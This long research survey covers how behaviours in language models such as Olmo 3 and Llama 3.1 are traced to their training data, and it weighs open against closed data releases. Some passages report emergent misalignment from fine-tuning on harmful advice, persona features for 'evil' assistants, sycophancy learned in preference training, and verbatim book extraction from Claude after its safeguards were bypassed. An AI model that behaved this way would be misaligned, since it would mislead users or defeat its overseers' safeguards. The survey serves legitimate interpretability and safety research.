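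In another test, they trained the midtrained model only on coding problems, or only on science and reasoning problems. Nearly all the behaviours still appeared, though bold text and comments about feelings were less common than after training on the full sample. A model trained only on programming exercises during SFT can't have learned to balance both sides of a political question from those exercises. Refusal didn't increase with this narrow training, but the model began to refuse when they added the examples that the judge or the classifier had ranked in the top 25% for refusal.

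### A control experiment

These failures might only mean that the ranking methods don't work. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice, like training on the bad answers Kowal and colleagues used, worsens a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, then retrained the model without them.

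| Method of choosing what to remove | Bad examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Known labels | 100% | 0.0% |

The judge was nearly perfect, so at least some of the methods work when the bad examples are obvious. EK-FAC found slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method did, but removing the examples it chose left twice as many misaligned answers as removing those the activation method chose. The share of bad examples a method finds therefore does not fully measure how well it identifies influential examples.

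The control was also much easier than the main experiment because half of its training data carried the same trait, while the comments on feelings appeared in one example in 500.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that traits can be unusually easy to detect when they are planted in the usual way, by giving a finished model extra training on examples of them. The researchers gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. For comparison with the usual method, they edited less than 2.5% of OLMo 2's real preference data and repeated the original preference training of the 1-billion-parameter model. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

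They then tried to detect the quirks in the models' activations on unrelated prompts. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average across all the trained models, but only 10.8% of the time when the quirk had been part of the real preference data. Another method, which amplifies the difference between the quirky model and the original, also did worst or second worst on these models for every quirk. SAEs gave too little signal to include in the main results.

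Dilution alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Mixing the quirk examples with an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to detect in some models and easier in others. Szablewski and colleagues tested whether tools could detect a quirk, not whether they could trace it to training examples. But most of the attribution methods that need little compute rely on the same activations, so success on a planted trait may overstate how well they would work on a natural one.

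### Why the results differ

The amount of data removed can't explain why Xiao and Aranguri succeeded where Rosser and Lee mostly failed. Xiao and Aranguri removed about 8% of their dataset, and Rosser and Lee removed 10% or 25% of theirs.

The two studies also agree more than their headline results suggest. Rosser and Lee could filter out refusal, Xiao and Aranguri reduced a failure to refuse, and Bhalla and colleagues' best-supported case was also a loss of refusals. The evidence that researchers can trace a trait and remove it by filtering therefore depends heavily on refusal, along with the stock phrase and the false denials in Tülu 3.

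The type of training probably affects how easily behaviour can be traced to examples. In a preference pair, subtracting the rejected answer from the preferred one leaves mostly what training will reward. An SFT example has only one answer, which mixes the trait being traced with everything else about how an assistant writes, such as its tone, layout and reasoning. Preference training also starts from a model that is already an assistant, while SFT turns the model into one, which any large enough set of examples may do, whatever its subject.

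Rosser and Lee's experiment was small, so its results are weak evidence about the full Olmo 3. Training a small correction on 25,000 examples might bring out habits the model already had without teaching it many new ones. Training all the weights on the full dataset might teach it more new habits, and those might be easier to trace. Their trained model gave a usable assistant's answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published SFT model. They also left out examples longer than 8,192 tokens, which excluded the longest reasoning.

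Rosser and Lee's own preferred explanation is that most of the traits were already present after midtraining, as parts of an assistant character that SFT brings out. Three of their results support it:

- They took answers by the published SFT model, cut them off just before a trait appeared, and had the midtrained model continue. For most traits, it continued in much the same way. Refusal and comments on feelings were the exceptions.
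- Olmo 3's midtraining mix already includes data from Tülu 3, which Ai2 reused in Dolci. Deleting an example from the SFT data may leave a similar one in the midtraining data.
- When they started from the model as it was before midtraining, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for comments on feelings. Training only on coding problems also reproduced the traits less fully.

This would also explain why deleting text worked for Tülu 3's stock phrase but not for Olmo 3's bold formatting. A model is unlikely to end its maths answers with "I hope it is correct" unless it learned to during SFT, but it could have learned bold formatting from many texts earlier in training.

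*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* suggests two other possible explanations. Some examples may show a trait too mildly for a filter to notice but still strengthen it in training. The other possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's answers even when those answers are unrelated to the traits. Experiments have shown this mainly when both models started from the same weights. Either explanation would make the traits hard to filter even if SFT were their only source, and Rosser and Lee say they can't rule out that kind of spread-out teaching.

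Narrow traits are generally easier to filter out than broad ones, but the same studies include exceptions. Filtering did not remove the fish fan fiction, which is a very narrow trait, or the comments on feelings, which involve a recognisable phrase that SFT seems to have taught. Where filtering worked, the stage under study had taught the model something it did not already do, and the relevant examples were easy to recognise. The broad traits look more like induction heads, which depend on the corpus as a whole rather than on particular documents.

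### Sources in more than one stage

Searching one training stage can turn up real examples of a trait and still miss an important source, as happened with the fan fiction. Bhalla and colleagues used text patterns to delete the fan-fiction examples from the preference data and trained again, but the model still became somewhat more willing to write the stories. They then searched Dolci's SFT data and found a much larger group of similar examples. They think the model had already learned to write these stories in SFT, and that other preference pairs, perhaps ones about fan fiction in general, strengthened the habit. They did not test this by deleting the SFT examples too.

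In Tülu 3, habits from SFT generally persisted through preference training and reinforcement learning, though they became stronger or weaker with no clear pattern. Someone who searched only the preference pairs for the source of such a habit would miss the SFT examples it came from.

Researchers disagree about which training stage causes sycophancy in Olmo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after preference training and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Nearly half of Dolci's preference pairs contrast a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers in another 125,000. Training on the first kind alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the second. As the title indicates,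 the examples don't need to be sycophantic themselves to have this effect, so they would be very hard to find by reading.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scores text from all the training stages by how strongly it activates a direction for sycophancy. Some SFT datasets score higher than preference data. In SmolLM3's training data, which is also public, a set of summarising exercises from SFT scored 0.092 and a set of preference pairs scored 0.047. A high score shows that a document activates the direction, but not that training on it makes a model more sycophantic. The comparison between kinds of preference pair is better evidence of influence because it involved training models on each kind. But Bhalla and colleagues found that preference training on Dolci hardly changed their Llama model's general sycophancy, which was already high after SFT. The effect of preference training may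 therefore depend on the model as well as the data.

Preference data and the SFT checkpoint alone would have given Xiao and Aranguri most of what they needed. The same release would have led Bhalla and colleagues to a few fan-fiction pairs but not to the larger group. Researchers can only find out which situation applies by looking at the other stages. Ai2 quotes Leon Bergen of Goodfire as saying that, with Olmo, "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. This was less true of some of the team's work, because many of their experiments, like Murray and colleagues', used Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data are private. If a trait was already present in Llama before post-training, neither team could have traced it further back.

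Olmo 3's data would allow a more decisive test, which none of these teams has run. Researchers could remove examples of a trait from both the midtraining and post-training data, then rerun both stages from the final pretraining checkpoint. Midtraining uses less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining, so a well-funded laboratory could afford to do this for the 7-billion-parameter model.

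## What can be learned when the training data are not available

Interpretability researchers do much of their work on open-weight models such as Llama 3.1. They can do this work without the pretraining text because many of their questions are about what the trained model does.

### Questions that need only the weights

A circuit is a group of attention heads and other model parts that do one job together. A researcher can find out what it computes by running the model on chosen inputs, switching parts off and seeing what changes. They can test whether a feature affects the output by adding its direction to the activations, which is called steering. They can also see how two features interact by strengthening one and measuring the other. None of this requires the training data, because the researcher can write the text to run the model on.

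*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) used steering to study why training on bad examples in one narrow area makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The researchers fine-tuned four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterwards, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The researchers compared SAE features in these models with those in copies trained on good advice. For each model, they picked about 30 features that had changed and whose labels included topics such as jailbreaks, manipulation or refusals.

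The team then strengthened features one at a time in the well-behaved copies, and about a fifth of the candidates produced misaligned answers. The feature with the strongest effect was in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and responds to users who ask the model to become an "evil" or uncensored assistant. With this feature strengthened, 62% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after the harmful training. Weakening a feature in a misaligned Gemma 2 reduced its rate of misaligned answers to about 1%. Random features from the same pool had almost no effect in the three models where the team tried them. This is good evidence that the chosen features help control the behaviour, and the team obtained it without using any of the models' pretraining text.

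### Public text as a stand-in

The same team then asked where the features came from, which was the first question for which the missing training text mattered. They ranked a million web documents from Dolma 3, Olmo 3's corpus, by how strongly the documents activated each of 23 features. The top documents included fan-site descriptions of villains, first-person accounts of coercive control and sarcastic opinion posts.

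To see whether such text could cause the misbehaviour, the team fine-tuned the models on it. In 21 of 23 cases, training on the raw documents strengthened the features those documents had activated. But when the team tidied human-written documents into questions and answers, at most 4.6% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, and a third were incoherent. The team then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, in a model that stayed coherent. Pairs inspired by random documents produced 4.0% in the same model. The subject matter evidently contributes, but so does either the question-and-answer form or something about model-written prose, and the experiment can't separate those two.

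Vetter and colleagues point out that these are only activating documents and the four models may never have read them. With the real corpus, the team could have checked whether the models had read them, but testing the documents' influence would have required retraining, which the team couldn't afford. So for this question, using a stand-in corpus was less of a drawback than it might seem, although a stand-in that lacks a whole kind of text can still lead to a wrong label.

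### Estimating what went into the corpus

Researchers can infer some properties of a private corpus from what the developer releases, such as the tokenizer. Even developers of closed models often publish the tokenizer so that customers can estimate what a request will cost. Most developers build it by byte-pair encoding, in which a program starts from single bytes, merges the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text into one token, and repeats. The finished tokenizer includes the merges in the order they were made.

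Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used the order of the merges to estimate the proportions of different kinds of text. If the tokenizer merged pair $m$ at step $t$, then $m$ was the most common pair at that point. Let $\alpha_i$ be the unknown share of text of kind $i$, and $c_{i,p}$ the frequency of pair $p$ in a public sample of that kind, after the earlier merges. Then

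$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p} \quad \text{for every other pair } p$$

Suppose "th" occurs 30 times per thousand characters in English and 6 times in program code, while a semicolon followed by a line break occurs 24 times in code and never in English. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon and line break first, then $24(1-\alpha) \ge 30\alpha + 6(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of English, so English made up at most 37.5% of the text. If it merged "th" first, English made up at least that much. Thousands of merges give thousands of such limits, and a linear program (a standard method for optimising under many constraints) finds the shares that violate them least.

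The team tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. The estimated shares were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points for five languages, and by about 1.3 points for five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages. The team then estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English and that around 60% of the text used to train Claude's was code.

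These estimates describe the tokenizer's training text, which can differ from the model's. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so most of the merges reflect text that OpenAI chose.

What a model writes is another clue. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) sampled text from a model with neutral prompts, sorted it with a classifier, and corrected for the classifier's known mistakes. If $C_{ij}$ is how often the classifier takes text of kind $i$ for kind $j$, the proportions it reports, $\bar p$, are related to the true ones, $\pi$, by

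$$\bar p \approx C^\top \pi$$

Suppose the classifier recognises 80% of encyclopedia text and mislabels 10% of web text as encyclopedia text. If it labels 24% of the model's output as encyclopedia text, then the true share, $\pi$, satisfies $0.8\pi + 0.1(1-\pi) = 0.24$, which gives 20%.

Luo and colleagues checked the method on eight models with documented training mixtures. With six broad categories, the estimate overlapped with the true mixture by 79% to 95%. The overlap was lower with finer categories, at 62% to 66% for the 17 used for the Pile and 30% for 87 programming languages. The user must also supply the list of categories, so the method can't discover a kind of text that isn't on the list.

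Methods that estimate the training mixture from a model's weights are at an earlier stage. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) predicts the shares of three corpora, but only for models with 90,000 to 150,000 parameters. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mix of fine-tuning data by measuring which kinds of example push the base model's weights in the direction that fine-tuning moved them. The average error per category was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal shares. The GPT-2 result is a modest gain, and it required labelled samples from the same source as the fine-tuning data.

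None of these methods gets very close to identifying the source of a feature. If a corpus was 60% code, a feature for indentation plausibly came from code, but a researcher would have assumed that anyway. A model's representations can also be used to predict how often a term appears in the training data, but these predictions are too imprecise for single names.

### Recovering memorised text

Models sometimes reproduce training text word for word. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report in *Extracting books from production language models* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet in some cases output entire books almost verbatim when its safeguards were bypassed. Such text is evidence of what a private corpus contains, but it probably overrepresents text that appeared there many times.

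Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered post-training examples from OLMo 2. One multiple-choice problem that the model generated had the same question, answer and working as a training example, but different wrong options. The two scored 0.70 on a standard measure of character similarity, below the usual 0.9 cutoff for memorisation, but 0.99 on a comparison of meaning. The team estimates that character matching would have found at most a tenth of the recoverable data.

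This comparison was possible because Ai2 publishes OLMo 2's post-training data. Qwen2.5 produced text that looks just like post-training examples, but nobody outside Alibaba can say whether it came from the model's post-training data.

Even a perfect completion can mislead, because models have completed passages that had been deleted from their training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues give examples such as a list of American presidents with their terms of office, and a title followed by "Part 1, Part 2, Part 3". *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated their experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, starting from 1,000 memorised passages. Many of the passages it found were software licences and other boilerplate. Someone who recovered a licence from a closed model would learn little about which of the thousands of copies of that licence were in the training data.

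### Testing whether a document was in the corpus

Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular document. The simplest test checks whether the model predicts the text unusually well. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so better tests compare the result with that of a reference model that was not trained on the document.

Early results looked good because the tests were badly designed. Researchers compared old Wikipedia articles, which were in the model's training data, with articles written after its training. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that learned to recognise differences in the writing. Without using the model, it identified 94.7% of the old articles and wrongly flagged 5% of the new ones.

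Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using Pythia's data order. They took the models at training step 97,000 and compared text used before that step with text used after it. The developers had shuffled the corpus, so the two sets differed only in whether the model had been trained on them. The usual score is how often a test ranks a document the model was trained on above one it wasn't, and guessing would score 0.5. Six published tests on five sizes of Pythia scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance.

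Stronger tests have some success at detecting whether a passage was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to 1 billion parameters. Scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 when they trained the target model in the usual way, with one pass through the text. Training a small model with two passes through half as much text raised the score from 0.62 to 0.74. They found no connection between how easily a passage could be extracted and how easily its membership could be detected.

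In the most informative experiment, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*) reran the midtraining of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, replacing some of the original text with 7,814 new documents. They chose each document at random from a pair similar in length, source and difficulty. Ai2 had already released a run with the same seed and data order, so the two runs differed only in these replacements.

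With the twin as the reference, the main test scored 0.767 on new documents that the model had read once. But when the threshold was set so that only 1% of unread documents raised a false alarm, the test caught just 3.8% of the documents the model had read. A refined score with a separate threshold for each source caught 31%. Repeated documents were much easier to detect, and somewhere between four and eight copies were enough to catch most of them.

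Part of the difficulty is that related texts have similar effects. Training on research papers made other papers, which were not in the training data, about 4.3% more probable per token. Training on a paper itself added only about another 2.3%. This also matters for tracing features, since a document's own effect can be smaller than that of related documents. The effect also fades, and documents from the first 4,000 of the 23,852 training steps had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end of training.

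Collections were much easier to detect than single documents. With 13 matched pairs, a test could detect 80% of the time that the model had read the collection. To reach the same rate, the test needed 14 pairs when it used a reference model trained on the same data in another order, and 87 when it used the public checkpoint from before midtraining. Someone testing a closed model would usually have no such model for comparison, and without any reference, the tests stayed close to chance.

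In a large corpus, it can also be unclear what it means for a document to be in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a document the model was not trained on may overlap heavily with one that it was. Someone tracing a feature could therefore rule out a document and still know little about whether the model had learned from the same words elsewhere.

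### Finding text with the same effect

If researchers can't recover the real training data, they can look for public text that would have changed the model in the same way. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, did this for fine-tuning, where the weights before ($\theta_0$) and after ($\theta_f$) are often both public. They searched for a set of examples $B$ whose combined training effect points from one to the other:

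$$\max_{B}\; \sum_{x \in B} -\nabla L(x, \theta_0) \cdot (\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

The method picks examples one at a time, so that each adds something the others lack. It repeats the comparison at points between the two sets of weights to imitate the missing checkpoints.

One test targeted a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to sort news stories into four topics. The team chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages, labelled them with the target model and trained a new model on them. The new model reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% from training on random passages and 88% from training on the real data. On a task with 14 categories, the method reached 60%, compared with 40% for random passages and 88% for the real data.

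This method recovers much of what the model learned from the data, but the passages were never in the news dataset. A researcher who named one of them as the source of a feature would be wrong, even if training on it produced the same feature. The method would also be hard to extend to pretraining, where the starting weights are random numbers that developers rarely publish and the path to the final weights is much longer.

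Other methods compare a fine-tuned model with its base model to describe what changed. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs both models on ordinary web text and collects the words that the fine-tuned model favours. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) compares only the two models' output probabilities. It recovered planted facts and a fictional person whom nobody had meant to include, but who was in the training data because the language model that wrote it had repeatedly invented the same character. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes. These methods work best when the fine-tuning was narrow and had a clear subject, and they do not list the source documents.

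### Attribution from the final model alone

Methods that attribute behaviour to training data often need only the final weights, not checkpoints or training code. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) argues that scores computed this way measure how sensitive the finished model is to an example, rather than how much the example contributed during training. Grosse and colleagues made a similar argument about influence functions.

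The direct test of sensitivity is to train the finished model a little more, with and without the example, and compare the results. The team did this with up to 100 random orderings per example and checked how well the common formulas predicted the outcome. Comparing gradients often worked well at first but got worse as the extra training went on. Influence functions were steadier but never matched the best results from comparing gradients. All the methods predicted poorly on an image classifier and on a BERT model that judged the sentiment of sentences.

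All of these methods still require the training examples, since a researcher can't compute the gradient of a document they don't have. A researcher can apply the same test to public documents, but that would show how Llama 3.1 responds to a document today, not what it learned from the text Meta used.

### Training a small model on known text

Researchers can also train a small model on public text and study that instead. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether changes to the training data affect small and large models similarly by training models of several sizes on ten different selections of text. If a selection made a 57-million-parameter model better at predicting some test text, it usually did the same for a 760-million-parameter model, which took 175 times as much compute to train. This held even on tests where the small model's answers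 were no better than guesses. Results from the smallest models, with 40 million parameters, were poor predictors of larger models' results on two of the six tests, both of which involve answering factual questions.

Small models are therefore a reasonable way to find out what a kind of text tends to teach a model. But Khaddaj and colleagues trained both sizes on the same text, and nobody outside Meta can do that for Llama 3.1. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that attribution through a substitute model could get much worse when its architecture differed from the original model's, even if the two had a similar number of parameters.

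A small model may also never form the feature. If it does, the experiment shows that a certain kind of text can produce the feature, but not that such text produced it in Gemma 3, which may have learned it from other data.

### Why the substitutes depend on open models

Researchers can measure the errors of most of these methods only on models whose training data are documented. Luo and colleagues needed models with known data mixtures, Barbero and colleagues needed OLMo 2's post-training data, and the fair tests of membership inference needed Pythia's data order. Without such tests, researchers might still believe that the method that recognised old Wikipedia articles by their style was detecting training data.

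Researchers can sometimes test a method against a known answer without a large public release of training data. Hayase and colleagues could train their own tokenizers with few resources. *DataDignity* (2026) describes training existing models further on invented encyclopedia articles, so that the true source of a model's answer is known even when the original corpus is private. As with other planted traits, success on these articles may overstate how well a method works on the rest of the model's knowledge.

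A few fully open models can therefore support research on many closed ones. The results apply less reliably to closed models that are larger or that differ more from the open ones in their data and post-training.

### Private access and public release

Tracing a feature requires access to the training data, but the data don't have to be public. The developer of a closed model has the text, the data order, the checkpoints and the training code, so it can trace features without these substitutes. Anthropic's and Cohere's influence studies traced outputs this way.

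A developer could also let outsiders query the corpus without releasing it. Outsiders could search an index and get back counts or short extracts. They could also submit a feature's direction, and the developer could run the model over the corpus on its own machines and return the documents that activate the feature most or have the highest influence scores. Search would allow much of what people do with OLMoTrace, and scoring would allow most research on the documents that activate a feature. Retraining would be harder, because the developer would have to pay for the run or let outsiders use its training system.

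One advantage of releasing training data publicly, rather than keeping it inside a company, is that outsiders can replicate studies that use it. Rosser and Lee could try a version of Goodfire's method on another Ai2 model without permission from either organisation, whereas nobody outside Cohere could do the same with Cohere's influence study.

Public data also let researchers investigate questions that nobody planned for. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of text for overlaps of at least 40 words with their new documents, rebuilt the data order, and replaced 0.2% of the training sequences. They could have done little of this with only a phrase-search tool.

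The last advantage of open data is that researchers don't depend on the developer. A developer that controls access can refuse questions whose answers would embarrass it, and outsiders can't tell whether the index it lets them search is complete. Independence matters most when the research is meant to check the developer's own claims.

Releasing a web corpus exposes the personal information in it, and the developer can't take the corpus back once people have downloaded it. Keeping the corpus private protects that information only partly, since models can reproduce memorised text, but recovering fragments from a model is much harder than searching a file.

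Storage is a smaller problem. OLMo 2's pretraining mix takes up 22.4 terabytes and its midtraining data another 5.1, which a company that trains large models can easily afford to host. The bigger problems are probably the work of checking and documenting the data and the commercial risk of giving competitors the data selection that makes a model good. Barbero and colleagues point out that competitors may already get some of this by training on a model's outputs.

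The security concern is that a published corpus could make dangerous material easier to find, or show attackers which websites to tamper with before data are next gathered from them. An open recipe can also expose data that someone adds later. If a hospital continued training an Olmo model on patient records, an outsider could follow the public recipe without the records to get a similar model for comparison. With such a reference model, Banaei and colleagues needed 14 document pairs instead of 87 to detect a collection in the training data.

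These drawbacks apply mostly to publishing the text, and much less to providing tools for scoring it. Giving outsiders access to such tools would therefore be a sensible compromise for a developer that won't publish its corpus, provided that outsiders can choose the features and an independent party can check the index. Outsiders still couldn't answer most of the questions in the last row of this table.

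| What the researcher needs | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No training data | What does a circuit compute? Does a feature change the output? How do two features affect each other? | Vetter and colleagues' steering experiments |
| Similar text | What kinds of passage activate a common feature? Roughly how much of the corpus was code? What might fine-tuning have taught? | Vetter and colleagues' million web pages; Hayase and colleagues on tokenizers; Morris and colleagues on fine-tuning |
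| The real text | Did a phrase or exam question appear, and how often? Which training documents activate a rare feature? To which of them is the finished model most sensitive? | OLMoTrace; Elazar and colleagues' counts; Wei and colleagues' final-model scores |
| The real text, its order and retraining | What had the model read when a feature formed? Would the feature have formed without certain documents? How much did one reading of a document change the model? | Chen and colleagues on induction heads; Nadkarni and colleagues on facts; Banaei and colleagues on single documents |

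## Which developers publish their training data, and why most do not

The companies behind the leading models do not publish their training text or the order in which the models were trained on it. The table lists the main releases available to outsiders for tracing as of the end of 2026.

| Release | Parameters | Pretraining text | Checkpoints and batch order | Post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
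| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 14 million to 12 billion | The Pile, about 300 billion tokens | 154 checkpoints per model; a script rebuilds any batch | None, base models only |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | 7 and 32 billion | Dolma 3, up to 5.93 trillion tokens | Checkpoints from every stage; reconstructed mixes | Dolci, with separate sets for each stage |
| Olmicro (Ai2) | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens | 1,707 checkpoints across the five sizes | None, base models only |
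| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 8 and 70 billion | About 15 trillion tokens from public sources, with the scripts that prepare them | Checkpoints from pretraining and, for Apertus 1.5 8B, after each post-training stage | Documented |
| Marin (led from Stanford) | 8 and 32 billion | Public datasets, 6.5 trillion tokens for the 32B model | Checkpoints from several phases | Public instruction data for the 8B model |
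| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 3 billion | Public datasets, 11.2 trillion tokens | Intermediate checkpoints | Fine-tuning and preference data |
| K2-V2 (LLM360) | 70 billion | About 15 trillion tokens | Checkpoints from several stages | Fine-tuning data |
| Comma v0.1 (EleutherAI and partners) | 7 billion | The Common Pile, 1 or 2 trillion tokens | Final weights and the training mix | None, base models only |
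| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | Many sizes | Partly published | Some post-training checkpoints | Partly published |

Pythia and the OLMo family remain the best choices for work that depends on the order in which a model read its training text. Merullo, Chen, Nadkarni, Banaei and their colleagues all had to work out what a model had read by a given step, and all used one of these two families.

Apertus is becoming a third option for studying post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes the way models use what they represent, includes Apertus 1.5 8B alongside OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 because its data are known and its developers released a checkpoint after every stage. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, preference training and final alignment. If a feature changes in only one stage, a researcher can start looking for the cause in that stage's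 data.

NVIDIA has published a large part of the Nemotron training data, but Ettinger and colleagues still class Nemotron Nano 9B as an open-weight model. Searching the published part can turn up some matching or activating documents, but if a search for a phrase finds nothing, the phrase could still be in the part that NVIDIA kept back. Some Nemotron models also start from Meta's Llama, whose pretraining text is private.

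The open releases share a lot of text. Olmo 3's pretraining mix takes its GitHub code and 152 billion tokens of mathematical web pages from datasets that Hugging Face built for its own SmolLM models. Its midtraining mix includes 5 billion tokens of questions and answers from NVIDIA. If two open models have the same feature, they may have learned it from the same documents, so the two models are not fully independent evidence.

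Even a full release can contain mistakes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that the main published version of OLMo 2 1B at the end of midtraining doesn't match the last checkpoint of the run it supposedly came from. This mismatch may account for some of the difference in performance at the start of post-training, which someone comparing the two stages could mistake for an effect of the new data. A subtler problem is that Olmo 3's published mixes include every document that contributed at least one token, so the model may have been trained on only part of a listed document.

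### Olmicro

Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 for researchers who had asked for small models they could study on modest hardware. Its main advantage for tracing is that retraining takes little compute. Pretraining the 275-million-parameter model takes about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips, so a laboratory with one of these machines could train ten versions, each leaving out a different set of documents, in under two weeks. The 2.7-billion-parameter model takes about a week on 16 of these machines.

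Olmicro is also much more capable than Pythia for its size. The largest Olmicro model averages 56.5 on Ai2's benchmarks, about the same as SmolLM3, and even the smallest does well above chance on multiple-choice questions. Researchers could therefore use retraining experiments to study features for abilities that Pythia lacks.

Pythia models of every size were trained on the same text in the same order, but the larger Olmicro models were trained on up to twelve times as much text as the smallest. This makes Olmicro harder to compare with Pythia. If a feature appears only in the largest Olmicro model, the cause could be the model's size or the extra text.

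Olmicro and Pythia also differ in architecture. Four-fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent: they carry forward a running summary of the text instead of accessing individual earlier tokens. The remaining fifth have ordinary attention heads. Some of the copying that induction heads do in Pythia may happen in Olmicro's recurrent layers, where a search for attention heads would miss it.

### Copyright and the loss of the Pile

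The Pile is the clearest case of copyright hindering the publication of training data. One of its components, Books3, contained about 191,000 books from a pirate website, according to Quartz's *The pipeline that fed creative work into AI systems*. In 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, found around 150 titles from its members' catalogues in Books3 and sent a takedown request to The Eye, which hosted the dataset. The group also contacted EleutherAI and Hugging Face, and Gizmodo reported that both referred it to The Eye, which removed the books.

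According to *The Pile (dataset)*, Books3 made up 108 of the Pile's 886 gigabytes. The rest of the corpus soon disappeared from The Eye too. In *No longer downloadable (and solution!)*, a Hugging Face user called monology first attributed the removal to "reasons unknown" and later to copyright. The user posted a backup, then a version without five components that might infringe copyright: Books3, BookCorpus2, OpenWebText2 and two collections of subtitles. Those five made up about 23% of the original. Neuronpedia takes its example passages for Olmo 3's features from a copy of this kind.

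The Pile also shows how fragile hosting can be. EleutherAI's official page for the corpus, *pile*, contains a description and a short loading program but none of the text. When the text disappeared from The Eye, the program stopped working. The link to a separately listed component also stopped working, and RomanCast asked in *FileNotFoundError* whether this was an error or intentional.

The withdrawal of a corpus doesn't invalidate earlier studies, but it makes them harder to check. Copies of the full Pile had already spread, and researchers were still using Pythia's exact training order in 2026. Some institutions may not let their staff work with such copies, though, and the smaller legal version can't fully replace the original:

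- A search for a line from a novel may find nothing even though Pythia read the novel.
- Counts of authors and fictional characters will be too low.
- Pythia's developers joined documents end to end before cutting them into sequences. Removing documents moves all the later cuts, so nobody can rebuild the original batches from the smaller version.
- A model trained on the smaller version will differ from Pythia for reasons that have nothing to do with the documents under study. Researchers would have to train a new baseline as well.

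EleutherAI responded by building a corpus that should be safer to share. It spent two years with partners on *The Common Pile v0.1*, eight terabytes of openly licensed and public domain text, and trained the two Comma models on it. The corpus is about nine times the size of the Pile, but less than a quarter the size of the 36.5 terabytes of web text from which Ai2 selected Olmo 3's web pages. It also leaves out most fiction and journalism from recent years. Researchers can trace what a Comma model learned, but the model may lack features that other models learn from those kinds of writing.

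Companies risk more by publishing their training data than EleutherAI did. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A published corpus would let any author check whether their work was in it. That would help authors, but it gives a company's lawyers a strong reason to object to publication.

### Personal data

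Public corpora can contain text that its writers never meant to publish. The Pile includes about a gigabyte of emails by Enron employees, which a US regulator made public while investigating the energy company. Anyone with a copy of the corpus can search those emails for a person's name.

Ai2 tried to filter out such material before training Olmo 3 on academic PDFs. Its crawler had collected 238 million PDFs, and about 156 million remained after Ai2 removed duplicates, files that were not in English and files that could not be converted to text. Ai2 then used Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to check the first page of each remaining PDF for government identity numbers, login details or sensitive information about a named person. It used a smaller Gemma model to classify each document by type from the first 5,000 characters.

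The team needed the second step because the same details can be harmless in one document and private in another. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. The filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs, or between seven and eight million. It probably missed some private documents, since a medical record on page 12 of a long file would not show up on the first page.

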